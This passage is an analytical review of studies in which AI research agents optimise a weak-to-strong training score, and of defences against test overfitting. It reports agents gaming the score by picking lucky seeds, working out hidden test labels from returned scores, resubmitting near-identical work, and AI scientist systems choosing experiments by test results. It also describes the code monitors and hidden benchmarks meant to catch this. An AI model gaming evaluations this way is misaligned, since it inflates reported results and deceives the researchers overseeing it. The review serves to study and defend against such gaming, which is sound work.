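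The same agents behaved differently when Bertran and colleagues told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs" and let them read the validation examples. For several tasks, the researchers also made overfitting easier by using smaller validation sets or wrong labels. In 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10% better than on unused data. Fresh agents given a short summary could not reproduce these gains.

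The agents in the April study were somewhere in between. They couldn't read the test labels, but their task was to raise a single number, and some found ways to exploit how the server calculated it. They also differed from Kaggle contestants in several ways that make the reassuring evidence less relevant.

Kaggle contestants know that they can lose by fitting the public test too closely, because a private test decides the winner. The agents' final result was their score on the test they had been using all along, so they weren't penalised for picking a lucky seed.

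Agents can also rerun the same code hundreds of times without getting bored or having to justify it to colleagues. People usually use their submissions to test new ideas, whose real effects are often larger than the noise between seeds.

The chat task also has less protection than ImageNet against overfitting through test reuse. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* cites theoretical work showing that this overfitting is harder when there are many possible answers. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, while each chat comparison has two.

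Finally, PGR magnifies small errors in accuracy. When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is five points, a one-point error, about what Roelofs and colleagues found among top submissions, changes PGR by 0.2. Kaggle's rankings could still hold despite such an error, but a claim to have recovered nearly all of a small gap might not.

Earlier experiments described in *AIRA_2* (2026) give some direct evidence of a problem with research agents. On MLE-bench, a set of Kaggle contests for AI agents, choosing each agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of entries that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. *AIRA_2* attributes this to agents gaming their own reported scores and to using one validation set for both the search and the final choice. But part of the improvement must be best-of-many luck, because the test scores used to choose the entries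 also determined the medals.

In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (2026), agents that designed training data made steady gains on the benchmarks they could see, but uneven gains on held-out ones. The paper recommends checking held-out results throughout the research, which is safe only if those results don't guide the search.

### Submission caps

Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed the agents' hacks only when the limit was very strict, such as about 10 submissions across hundreds of hours of research. At any practical limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same hacks appeared, including picking seeds and working out test labels from returned scores. Wen and colleagues therefore allowed unlimited submissions, while acknowledging that this made reward hacking worse. They don't list the limits they tried or the resulting PGRs.

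Capping submissions does little to reduce the bias from seed selection, partly because that bias grows slowly with the number of submissions. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.05, cutting submissions from 100 to 10 reduces the bias only from 0.13 to 0.08. An agent can also discard some runs before submitting, for instance those that fit the weak labels badly, and save its submissions for the best candidates.

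A very strict cap also makes good methods harder to find. Agents need feedback, and ten scores over hundreds of hours would leave them guessing most of the time.

Another approach is to return less information about each submission. Moritz Hardt and Avrim Blum's Ladder algorithm for competition leaderboards updates a contestant's score only when a new submission is clearly better than their previous best. Bertran and colleagues tried a stricter version that tells the agent only whether each model beat the best so far. On all eight datasets, agents with this one-bit feedback did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw full scores, so hiding the exact score need not slow research down.

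An agent can still pick seeds under the one-bit version, because the answers reveal which seed is best so far, but the error in the final accuracy is limited. With 5,000 test examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, Bertran and colleagues' basic formula bounds this error at about 4.7 percentage points with 95% confidence. A refined version can roughly halve the bound when accuracy is high. On a 20-point gap, an error of 4.7 points changes PGR by 0.24, so a useful guarantee would require a much larger test set.

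Having a fresh agent reproduce the result may be a more practical check. If the agent receives the method but not the seed or the trained model, it can't reuse the lucky run. It should repeat the training several times, because a single new run could also be lucky or unlucky.

### AI scientists that choose by test results

In the April study, the agents began selecting seeds by test score on their own. Some automated research systems do this kind of selection by design. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) is a controlled study of two of these systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Both are open-source programs that plan experiments, run them and write a paper about the results.

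Luo and colleagues invented a task so that the language models inside these systems could not have been trained on it before. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether to accept or reject it. The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The data had 20,000 training, 5,000 validation and 10,000 test examples.

Both systems run several experiments and use a language model to judge which is most promising. Luo and colleagues tested whether test results influenced that judgement:

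1. They let each system carry out research projects and collected five candidate experiments from each project. The candidates had the same order, from best to worst, on training, validation and test results.
2. They made a second version of each set with the test results reversed. The candidate with the best training and validation results now had the worst test result, and the other way round.
3. They asked the system to choose from the original set and from the altered one.

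They used 20 projects for each system and repeated each choice ten times, for 200 choices per version. A system that ignored test results would choose the same candidates from both versions. The table shows how often each candidate won.

| Rank by training and validation results | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
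| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate from the original sets, but chose it almost half of the time when that candidate had the best test result. Agent Laboratory changed its choices less and still picked the top candidate more often than any other.

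The reversal creates an unusual situation, which may account for some of the change. A careful researcher who saw excellent validation results and poor test results might suspect a bug and reject that experiment. Even so, the researcher would have used the test to choose, and could no longer present it as an independent check. Luo and colleagues measured only which experiments the systems chose, not how much this inflated the accuracy in the finished papers. In a separate experiment, they found no sign that either system trained on test data.

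Readers would struggle to notice selection by test results in a finished paper, because papers normally present only the chosen experiment. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to check for this kind of selection in 200 projects, half of which had it. The model caught 32% of the affected projects when it had only the paper, and 67% when it could also read the code and the full logs. Its false alarm rate was 25% with only the paper and 27% with the additional material.

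## Working out test labels from returned scores

Wen and colleagues also found agents that worked out some of the hidden test labels from the scores the server returned. This is possible because an exact score contains information about individual labels when every test item has just two possible answers.

If two submissions differ in only one prediction, one of them has exactly one more correct answer, so comparing their scores shows which answer is right. This also works when the reported score is PGR instead of accuracy, because PGR rises and falls with the student's accuracy.

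The agents estimated how uncertain they were about each test item and obtained the labels of the five they were least sure of. Wen and colleagues don't say how many agents did this, how often, or on which of the three tests.

This weakness predates AI research agents. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (2015) shows that a contestant whose classifier is already good can sometimes infer a few test labels with complete certainty from a single AUC score. In *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (2017), Whitehill describes using returned scores to achieve a perfect result in the first stage of a Kaggle contest on cancer screening. He ranked fourth among 848 contestants in that stage without training a classifier for the task.

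### How much leaked labels can add

A leaked label raises the score only if the student had that item wrong. Let *n* be the number of test items and *G* the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling, written as a fraction. Then

rise in PGR = errors corrected / (*n* × *G*)

The denominator of the gap-recovered score is how many more test items the ceiling model gets right than the supervisor. With 1,000 items and a 20-point gap, the denominator is 200, so each corrected error adds 0.005 to the score.

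| Test items | Gap | 1 error corrected | 5 errors corrected | 100 errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 points | 0.01 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 20 points | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 5 points | 0.02 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| 5,000 | 20 points | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.1 |

Five leaked labels would usually correct fewer than five errors. A student that is completely unsure about a yes-or-no item is right about half the time, so the expected gain in the second row is closer to 0.0125 than 0.025.

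The documented leak therefore can't explain most of a score like 0.97. On a test with 1,000 items and a 20-point gap, rising from the human baseline of 0.23 to 0.97 would take 148 corrected errors. For five labels to produce that rise, the ceiling model would have to answer fewer than seven more test items correctly than the supervisor, but Wen and colleagues chose the two models because the gap between them was substantial. Five labels could still decide which of two close entries comes first, since four corrected errors in the same example raise a score from 0.95 to 0.97.

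Working out labels on a larger scale could explain a large score. Submissions were unlimited, so the server would not have stopped an agent from doing this for hundreds of items, and the agent could have shared the labels with the others on their forum. Wen and colleagues don't report that this happened. They don't state how many items the chat test has, so the 1,000 used here is only an illustration. They released the data, so anyone can count the items, measure the gap and redo the calculation.

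### The difference from a lucky run

An agent that picks a lucky seed still submits its model's own predictions, so rerunning the saved model on the same test gives the same high score. The luck can be detected only by testing the model on new questions. An agent that knows some of the test labels can instead write them straight into its submission, which raises the score even if the trained model hasn't improved at all, including on the test questions.

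A reviewer can catch this by running the saved model and comparing its predictions with the submitted ones. The check can fail if the agent has also trained the model on the leaked labels, because the model may have memorised them.

Leaked labels can also raise PGR much further than luck can. In the earlier seed example, going from 100 runs to 1,000 added only 0.03 to the expected best PGR. With leaked labels, the hundredth corrected error adds as much as the first, although errors get harder to find once the agent has dealt with the items it was unsure about.

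### Rounded scores

The simplest defence is to return a less precise score. If the server in the example rounds PGR to the nearest 0.05, correcting one error changes the returned score only about one time in ten. Honest researchers lose little, because a new random seed can easily change PGR by 0.05.

But rounding doesn't protect against someone who combines weak evidence from many scores. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) simulated a contest with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. They submitted random guesses and combined those that happened to score better than chance. The combined submission scored much better than 50% on the public labels, but no better than guessing on the other 8,000.

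Blum and Hardt prove that this works even if the server rounds accuracy to steps as large as 1/√*n*. For 1,000 test items, a step that size is 3.2 percentage points, or 0.16 in PGR on a 20-point gap. Rounding more coarsely than their proof covers would hide many real improvements and slow honest research.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own solution is the Ladder. The server chooses a margin, η, and handles each submission as follows:

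1. It computes the submission's accuracy on the hidden labels.
2. If this beats the best accuracy reported so far by more than η, the server returns the new accuracy, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, and records it as the new best.
3. Otherwise it returns the old best again.

With a margin of one percentage point on a test of 1,000 items, an agent would have to correct more than ten errors before the server returned a new score.

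The Ladder also limits what an agent can learn over a long series of submissions. Accuracy can't rise above 100%, so the server can announce only about 1/η improvements, however many submissions it receives. A list of those improvements, with the submission and new score for each, is enough to reconstruct everything the server returned. Because there are relatively few possible lists, Blum and Hardt can bound the chance that any of them leads to a model whose accuracy is badly overestimated.

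For *k* submissions and a suitable margin, the bound on the error in the reported best accuracy grows in proportion to

(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3)

On an ordinary leaderboard, the error from combining random guesses can grow as √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of test items. On a test of 1,000 items, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 makes that error ten times larger, while the Ladder's bound grows by only about 12%.

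The guarantee is still weak for small tests. With 1,000 items, 100 submissions and the best choice of margin, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that the reported accuracy is within about 33 percentage points of the true accuracy. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) improved the bound by adding randomness. Halving the error takes eight times as much test data under the original bound and a little under six times as much under the new one.

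In Blum and Hardt's experiments, the Ladder did far better than its guarantee. Even when they adapted their attack to it, the reported score was no further off than one would expect from picking the best of the same number of random guesses. They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The rankings hardly changed, apart from a few swaps between neighbouring places in the top ten, and those differences were not statistically significant.

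Those experiments used a version that calculates the margin from how much the new submission's errors differ from those of the previous best. This is convenient for ordinary contests, but the margin shrinks when the two submissions are almost identical, so a fixed margin is safer against an agent that edits a few predictions at a time.

### What the Ladder costs honest researchers

The Ladder hides small improvements as well as small leaks. When the gap is 20 percentage points, a margin of one point hides any PGR gain of up to 0.05. A researcher who finds four separate improvements of 0.03 each would have to combine at least two of them to see the score change.

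The Ladder also hides how bad a failed attempt was. Wen and colleagues say that their agents usually ran extensive ablation studies, removing one part of a method at a time to see which parts matter. Under the Ladder, every version that is no better than the best so far gets the same reply, whether the removed part was useless or essential.

Bertran and colleagues found that agents did just as well when they learned only whether each model beat the best so far. This is encouraging, but their agents could compare methods themselves using part of their correctly labelled training data, which the agents in the April study could not do.

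Bertran and colleagues' version has no margin, so it would still respond to a single corrected error. It protects the result by limiting the number of submissions and improvements. On five classification datasets, with at most 50 submissions and seven improvements, validation accuracy was within 1.9 percentage points of accuracy on unused data.

For a test of 1,000 items with the same limits, their basic formula gives a margin of error of 10.5 points, or 0.53 in PGR on a 20-point gap. A PGR of 0.97 would then show with 95% confidence only that the true value was above 0.44, leaving aside any error in the weak and ceiling scores. That would still be enough to show an improvement over 0.23.

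Running several agents at once makes the Ladder harder to use. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of separate accounts. By that rule, nine agents with a Ladder each would need about nine times as much test data. A single Ladder for the whole team avoids this, but an agent trying a new direction would get no useful feedback until it beat the team's best result. If another agent had already reached 0.93, the method that scored 0.68 would have looked no different from one that scored zero. This could discourage the variety of approaches that seems to have helped the team with assigned directions.

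### Feedback on several tests

Wen and colleagues suggest that future agents should work on several datasets at once, so that they don't specialise in the quirks of one. Returning a separate score for each dataset would weaken the Ladder's protection, because a submission can then be the best in many different ways. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that for a fixed number of scores, the test data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of scores also grows with that logarithm, the test data needed in the worst case grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

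They also tested this on public results from four language-model benchmarks. Their artificial entries sent each question to one of two existing models, chosen at random, and a final entry combined the choices that the feedback had favoured. They counted how often this final entry came first on the reused test but not on held-out questions. One kind of feedback reported an entry's overall score only if it set a new record. The other reported an entry's scores on every task unless an earlier entry was at least as good on all of them and better on at least one.

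The final entry was a false winner in 48.5% of trials on average with overall scores, and in 95.2% with task scores. It never came first on the held-out questions. Requiring a minimum improvement helped, for example on HELM Capabilities, one of the benchmarks.

| Feedback | False winners, no margin | False winners, margin of 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score only | 56.0% | 8.4% |
| Scores for each task | 93.2% | 66.8% |

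These were deliberate attacks with 32,768 submissions, so ordinary research may be much less vulnerable. Allouah and Duchi also found that larger margins can hide real improvements. A server that tests agents on several datasets could return one combined score, but this would make it harder for the agents to see where a method fails.

### Hidden inputs and a final test

The agents could easily change one answer at a time because they submitted lists of answers. The server could instead keep the questions hidden and have agents submit a trained model, which the server would run. An agent that has never seen a question can't easily look up its label or write the answer into a submission. If the model has to judge one item at a time, it also can't work out which answer is most common across the test.

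Hiding the test inputs slows honest researchers somewhat and limits what they can do. The server has to run every model, including all 16 for a method that averages 16 seeds, and its operators have to make sure that submitted code can't read the labels. Methods that learn from the unlabelled test questions would no longer work. Agents also couldn't read the questions a model got wrong, though they could study similar ones in the training data. Hiding the inputs doesn't prevent seed selection either, because the server still returns a score for each model.

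The remaining defence is a final test on fresh items, scored once after the search is over. Labels leaked during the search don't help on this test, because they belong to other items. Whitehill concludes that contests should rank people only on data that the scoring program never used for feedback, as Kaggle does with its private test.

A final test doesn't slow the search, since agents can still get exact scores on the development test. Its main drawback is that it takes labelled data away from development, and a team that resumes work after a disappointing result needs a new final test. The team also has to choose its entry beforehand, because scoring nine entries and reporting the best would bring back some of the selection bias.

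Testing on fresh items from the same chat datasets would expose leaked labels and lucky seeds, but not a shortcut that works throughout those datasets. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' methods on different datasets.

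## Transfer to new datasets and to a production model

Wen and colleagues took two methods the agents had developed on the chat data and applied them to the maths and coding data. They trained new students each time, so this tested whether the methods worked elsewhere, not whether a student trained on chat could judge mathematics. They could retune a method's settings but not add or remove parts.

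The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The other method reached 0.75 on maths but made results worse on coding, according to Anthropic, which gives no figure. Most of the baselines that the human researchers tuned scored about 0.2, and Anthropic describes 0.47 as double the human baseline.

The best method also recovered some of the gap on maths problems, where a lucky seed or a leaked label from the chat test couldn't help, so it must exploit something that is also present in the new data. But it recovered only half as much of the gap on coding, so its success depends heavily on the task.

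### Why the other method failed on code

Wen and colleagues explain that the other method relies heavily on the strong student's zero-shot predictions, which were much worse on code than on maths. They don't name the method, but the description fits EM Posterior, which uses the untrained strong model's predictions to estimate which weak labels are wrong.

EM Posterior shows how bad zero-shot predictions can do active harm. It has no correct labels, so it judges the supervisor's reliability by how well the weak labels fit the strong model's opinions. Suppose the supervisor is right 65% of the time and the strong model 52% of the time, and their errors are independent. They then agree on

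0.65 × 0.52 + 0.35 × 0.48 = 50.6%

of the examples, which is almost what two coin flips would give. The method can't tell which of the two is guessing. Since it takes the strong model's opinions as its starting point, it will tend to conclude that the supervisor is uninformative and train the student on the strong model's guesses. The labels then get worse, falling from 65% correct to about 52%.

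If the strong model is right 80% of the time, as it might be on maths, the same procedure improves the labels from 65% to about 80%. The method's success therefore depends on the strong model's zero-shot accuracy, which the method itself can't measure. A few hundred correctly labelled examples would be enough to measure it and predict which of these outcomes to expect.

### Retuning on the new data

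Wen and colleagues call the maths and coding data held-out. This is reasonable for the design of the two methods, because the agents had developed both on chat data, but Wen and colleagues don't say how many settings they tried or how they chose between them. If they compared PGRs on the test questions, those questions were no longer held out for the tuned method.

Luck in the tuning probably doesn't explain the results. If chance errors in PGR have a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of 20 equally good settings will score about 0.09 too high on average. Subtracting this would leave 0.85 on maths and 0.38 on coding, both well above 0.2. The human researchers had tuned the baselines too, so the baseline scores may have some of the same bias.

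Real differences between settings are a bigger problem. Suppose half of the reasonable settings for a method give a PGR of 0.8 on a new dataset and the other half give 0.2. Researchers with correct labels will find a good setting and report 0.8, but supervisors who lack those labels and pick a setting at random would get 0.5 on average.

Reporting the result with the original chat settings next to the tuned result would show how much retuning contributes. Researchers could also choose settings, like seeds, by agreement with the weak labels. A weaker safeguard would be to tune on the ordinary test questions and report PGR only on the harder OOD questions. This would remove most of the effect of luck, but it would still use correct labels to choose the settings.

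It is also unclear what counted as keeping a method unchanged. The 0.93 method depends on swapping the order of two chat answers, but a maths or coding item has only one solution to judge. If the best method works in a similar way, someone must have replaced the swap, perhaps by asking both whether the solution is right and whether it is wrong.

The new data also contained the patterns that the agents' shortcuts relied on, which persist in out-of-distribution splits. Neither method was designed to use those patterns, but a method that looks for consistent structure in a model's internal activity could still pick up the style of a solution's author. Wen and colleagues don't report checking for this with random weak labels or with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each author.

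### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

For their other test, Wen and colleagues applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2025. They used Anthropic's production training infrastructure and a dataset of chat answers compared for helpfulness. Their best configuration improved the result on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

Accounts of this trial differ on which method it used. Anthropic describes it as the agents' "most effective method". The Decoder's news report, *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, repeats this and adds that the winning method's effect vanished in production. But Wen and colleagues identify the method as EM Posterior, which had a PGR of 0.78 on chat, and call it only one of the top-performing ideas.

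Their version is more likely to be right because it is more specific and attributes the failure to weak label correction, which is what EM Posterior does. If so, nobody has reported trying either the method that reached 0.97 or the one that reached 0.93 on a production model. And if EM Posterior was also the method that failed on code, the production trial used the less robust of the two methods from the earlier test.

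The size of the effect is hard to interpret because Wen and colleagues don't report the weak score or the ceiling, which are both needed to calculate PGR. Half a point of accuracy would add 0.025 to PGR if the gap between the two were 20 points, but 0.5 if it were one point. Le and colleagues' published figures for their Qwen models imply a gap of less than one point on four of six preference datasets.

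Detecting an effect this small also takes a large test. Suppose that only one of the two models, with or without the method, is right on 10% of the comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about one point. A half-point gain would be twice its standard error only with about 16,000 comparisons, even before allowing for differences between training runs. The trial is therefore evidence against a large improvement in accuracy, but not against a small one. The 0.5 figure may also be slightly too high, since it comes from the best of several configurations.

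### Possible reasons for the null result

Anthropic thinks the result may reflect the limits of an early trial, which tested one idea with a simple scoring method. It also sees the result as an example of the agents exploiting opportunities particular to their models and data, so their methods may not work elsewhere. But if the scoring method was at fault, the trial is weak evidence about whether EM Posterior depends on small models. The original 0.78 may also have been too high because the agents had overfitted to the chat test.

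| Explanation | What it predicts | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to the chat test | With the original Qwen models, PGR falls well below 0.78 on new chat comparisons from the same sources | Repeat the method with new seeds and new comparisons |
| Dependence on the original models or data | PGR stays near 0.78 on those comparisons but falls when the models or the data change | Change the models and the data separately |
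| Poor reading of Sonnet 4's preferences | The gain appears once a better technique reads them more accurately | Keep the model and data, but change the technique |

More than one of these could be true.

The most direct evidence is Wen and colleagues' finding that the preferences the program measured in Sonnet 4 were too weak to correct many labels. The program measured them by asking the base model to choose between answers A and B with a single token and comparing the probabilities of the two letters.

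The formula for EM Posterior shows why this would change almost nothing. Suppose the program estimates that the supervisor is right 65% of the time, whichever answer is better. The strong model can overturn a weak label only if it is more than 65% confident in the opposite answer. If it gives A a 55% chance of being better, the new probability for A is about 40% when the weak label says B and about 69% when it says A. The student therefore trains on almost the same labels as in plain weak-to-strong training and gets almost the same score. On code, however, the strong model's bad guesses could replace better labels and make the student worse.

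Overfitting to the chat test can't explain the weak preferences in Sonnet 4, because the program reads those preferences before it corrects any labels or trains a student. Overfitting may still have inflated the 0.78 score, but some other problem must have affected the production trial.

Model size is not an obvious explanation for the poor result either. Larger models usually give better zero-shot answers, and Wen and colleagues suggest that methods relying on those answers may fail on small models. If anything, EM Posterior should have worked better on Sonnet 4 than on a four-billion-parameter Qwen.

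The data are a more plausible cause, because production comparisons may often be between two good answers with no clear winner. Canavan and colleagues argue that researchers often test elicitation methods on unusually convenient data, where every example has a well-defined answer, the training set is balanced and no other feature stands out more than the truth. They built datasets that each lacked one of these properties. No method they tested was reliable on any of these datasets, and combining methods only partly helped.

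The people who labelled the production data may also have followed preferences that a base model wouldn't associate with a better answer. A larger model wouldn't necessarily help. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a 70-billion-parameter Llama failed to identify a hidden preference for poems about the sun.

A cheap first step would be to check how often Sonnet 4's weak preferences point to the correct answer. With 400 correctly labelled comparisons, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points, so there are three fairly easy cases to tell apart:

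- If the preferences are right about 80% of the time, the model knows the answer but expresses too little confidence. Rescaling its probabilities might be enough to fix the method.
- If they are right about half of the time, but the model does much better when it reasons before answering, the single-token question was a poor way to read its preferences.
- If no technique does much better than chance, the problem probably lies in the data, or in what the model has learned about them.

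Wen and colleagues suspect that their elicitation was at fault. They had not tried letting the model reason before answering, or comparing the probabilities it assigns to the text of each answer. A linear probe trained on a few correct labels would also be a useful diagnostic, but it could not be part of a weak-to-strong method because it needs those labels.

Researchers could separate the effect of the models from that of the data by running EM Posterior with the Qwen models on the production comparisons and with Sonnet 4 on the original chat data. If the method works for Sonnet 4 on the original data but for neither Sonnet 4 nor Qwen on the production data, the production data are the problem. If it works for Qwen on both datasets but for Sonnet 4 on neither, the method depends on the smaller models or on how the program reads the larger one. Sonnet 4 may have seen the public chat datasets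 during pretraining, so its results on them would need careful interpretation. Each run would also need its own weak score and ceiling.

### Replications and other model pairs

As of early December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the April study or a test of the agents' methods on another pair of models. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists the study among experiments with automated research but cites only its original result. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's later study, since retitled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), gave agents a different task. It would also not count as independent, because Wen and Kirchner worked on the April study.

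Arcadia Impact's *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects that ran automated researchers on other problems, each with a team of four to six Claude agents and a shared leaderboard. In one, an agent decided that the held-out score was mostly noise and made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row to exploit the noise. In another, all the agents resubmitted the same work in the hope of a higher score, and agents in a second run with a different Claude model did much the same. These cases support the April reports of agents exploiting noisy scores, but they have no bearing on whether a PGR of 0.97 is reproducible.

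The closest independent evidence on other models comes from Le and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiments, published in May 2026. They applied the same training methods to two pairs of models but did not test any of the agents' methods. In one pair, a 1-billion-parameter Llama supervised an 8-billion-parameter one, and in the other, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 supervised an 8-billion-parameter one. One of their datasets was HelpSteer3, which also supplied some of the April study's chat data.

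The table gives their results on HelpSteer3, with gains in percentage points over the weak supervisor. Anchoring, their own method, penalises the student when its internal activity drifts too far from that of the original strong model.

| Training method | Llama gain | Llama PGR | Qwen gain | Qwen PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.71 | 0.32 | −3.06 | −0.88 |
| Confidence loss | −2.12 | −0.40 | −2.30 | −0.66 |
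| Anchoring | 3.57 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

Changing the models while keeping the data and method fixed lowered the PGR from 0.67 to 0.10. Plain fine-tuning beat the supervisor on all six preference datasets with Llama but on only three with Qwen. A method's score on one pair of models is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another, even when a person designed the method and no agent searched for a high score.

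Le and colleagues also tested students on preference datasets outside their training data, which is a harder test than retraining with the same method. Plain students fell short of the ceiling by an average of 6.37 points on unfamiliar data, compared with 1.01 on familiar data. Weak labels accounted for only 1.15 of the 6.37 points. The rest remained when the strong model trained on correct labels, so better weak-to-strong methods would not remove most of the shortfall.

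Repeating the April study in full would cost about $18,000, but checking one of its methods should be much cheaper. Wen and colleagues published pseudocode for EM Posterior, along with the datasets and baselines. The method fine-tunes the student twice, and each run takes less than two hours on the original models, so five new seeds would need under 20 hours of fine-tuning. The pseudocode leaves out some settings, which anyone repeating the experiment would have to choose without looking at the test scores.

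## The August 2026 study with a hidden benchmark and monitors

In the study that Chen and colleagues published in August 2026, automated researchers looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models. The study does not test weak-to-strong training, since it has no weak supervisor and its score does not measure elicitation. It still helps in judging the April result, because agents again spent days raising a score much like PGR, and Chen and colleagues added safeguards that the April study lacked.

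The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Five of them worked on each kind of misbehaviour for up to 48 hours, sharing a forum and a leaderboard. An agent proposed a method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received its scores and tried again. The targets were open models with two to seven billion parameters.

### A similar fraction with a fixed ceiling

For each benchmark, the score is

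share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained target model's score, and the optimum is always 1, a perfect score. If a model answers honestly 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap.

A fixed ceiling can't be too low, unlike the measured one in PGR, so no method can score above 1. The gap can't become tiny either, because Chen and colleagues used only benchmarks on which the target model's baseline was below 0.9. This leaves a gap of more than 10 percentage points, or about 20 test items on a benchmark of average size.

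The zero point is also more useful, because a method that makes the model worse than it was before training gets a negative value. PGR is not always negative in that case.

The drawback is that nobody knows whether a perfect score is possible. Mistakes in a benchmark's answers, or the limits of a two-billion-parameter model, could put the best achievable score well below 1. The best method for sycophancy closed 26% of the gap, and the best one for reward hacking closed 96%. The formula can't show whether the sycophancy methods were worse or their benchmarks were harder. A measured ceiling has other problems, but it would give some indication of which explanation is right.

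### Combining the benchmarks

Agents optimised three to five benchmarks for each kind of misbehaviour. Their overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed, which for *n* benchmarks is

overall score = (*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps has an ordinary mean of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. A method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall. In a side experiment on sycophancy that restricted the training methods, the best entry closed 41% of the gap on one benchmark but 1.5% on another, and scored 6.0% overall.

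This makes it hard to win by exploiting a quirk of one benchmark, but it also makes the overall score very sensitive to noise in the weakest result. Suppose a method closes 90%, 90% and 1% of three gaps, for an overall score of 20%. If the weakest benchmark has 200 questions and a gap of 50 points, one more correct answer raises the share of that gap closed to 2% and the overall score to 25%. An agent in that position has a good reason to rerun the evaluation, since it might score higher by chance.

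### The other safeguards

Chen and colleagues used several further protections:

- Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions. A separate evaluator ran the model and returned its scores, so agents never saw the test items and couldn't change one answer at a time to work out a label.
- The evaluator disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities, whatever its safety score.
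- Before training, a monitor running Claude Opus 4.8 read the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data, or that took training examples from the agent itself or from any larger model.
- The agent also had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing any result. Another monitor compared the paper with the code, and any later change to the code needed new approval.
- One benchmark for each kind of misbehaviour stayed hidden from the agents, under a user account that only the evaluator could read.
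- Petri, an automated audit that holds conversations with the model, provided the final test.

The check on general abilities catches only large drops. It used 300 questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, 200 maths problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions. A method failed only if its 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. With 200 questions and 70% accuracy, each interval extends about six points either way, so the score has to drop by nearly 13 points for the method to fail.

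Chen and colleagues estimate that the check misses drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points. IFEval scores fell for all ten methods they report, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that the methods preserved general capability, but later changed this to "largely preserving". Comparing the model's answers to the same questions before and after training would detect smaller losses without more questions.

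### How the hidden benchmark became a validation set

Each hidden benchmark had to test the same kind of misbehaviour as the visible ones, but with different data. The next table shows what was new in each hidden benchmark and the share of the gap that the best method closed on the visible ones.

| Misbehaviour | Gap closed on visible benchmarks | What was new in the hidden benchmark |
|---|---|---|
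| Reward hacking | 96% | Text-adventure games that pit reward against ethics |
| Deception | 82% | Different incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | An agent that uses tools |
| Jailbreaks (giving harmful help after a trick prompt) | 67% | Another kind of trick and another grading scheme |
| Social bias | 60% | Scenes with two people, and new occupations |
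| Privacy violation | 57% | Questions about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law |
| Power seeking | 41% | New games from a benchmark the agents also optimised |
| Hallucination (claims that a source doesn't support) | 40% | Checking summaries |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% | Longer conversations with repeated pushback |

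The tests for privacy and power seeking are weaker than most of the others because their hidden items came from another part of a benchmark that the agents were already optimising for.

Chen and colleagues did not use the hidden benchmark to make any choices at first, so it was a held-out evaluator. But they then needed one method per kind of misbehaviour for the audit and for tests on larger models. They took the top three methods from each leaderboard and chose the one that scored best on the hidden benchmark. That score is partly the result of selection, since the winner may have been lucky on those questions. They acknowledge that the hidden benchmark became a validation set for this choice, and that Petri, which they did not use to choose anything, is the test.

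The researchers avoided selection bias in the hidden-benchmark result by reporting the method that led the visible leaderboard, even if another of the top three did better on the hidden data. Choosing from three candidates also adds much less bias than choosing from 150.

The tests on larger models are less independent, because they reused the hidden benchmark that had helped the researchers choose the method. A method that happened to suit those questions could keep its advantage, although luck in training the original small model can't carry over, since the researchers trained a new model.

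### Results on unseen tests

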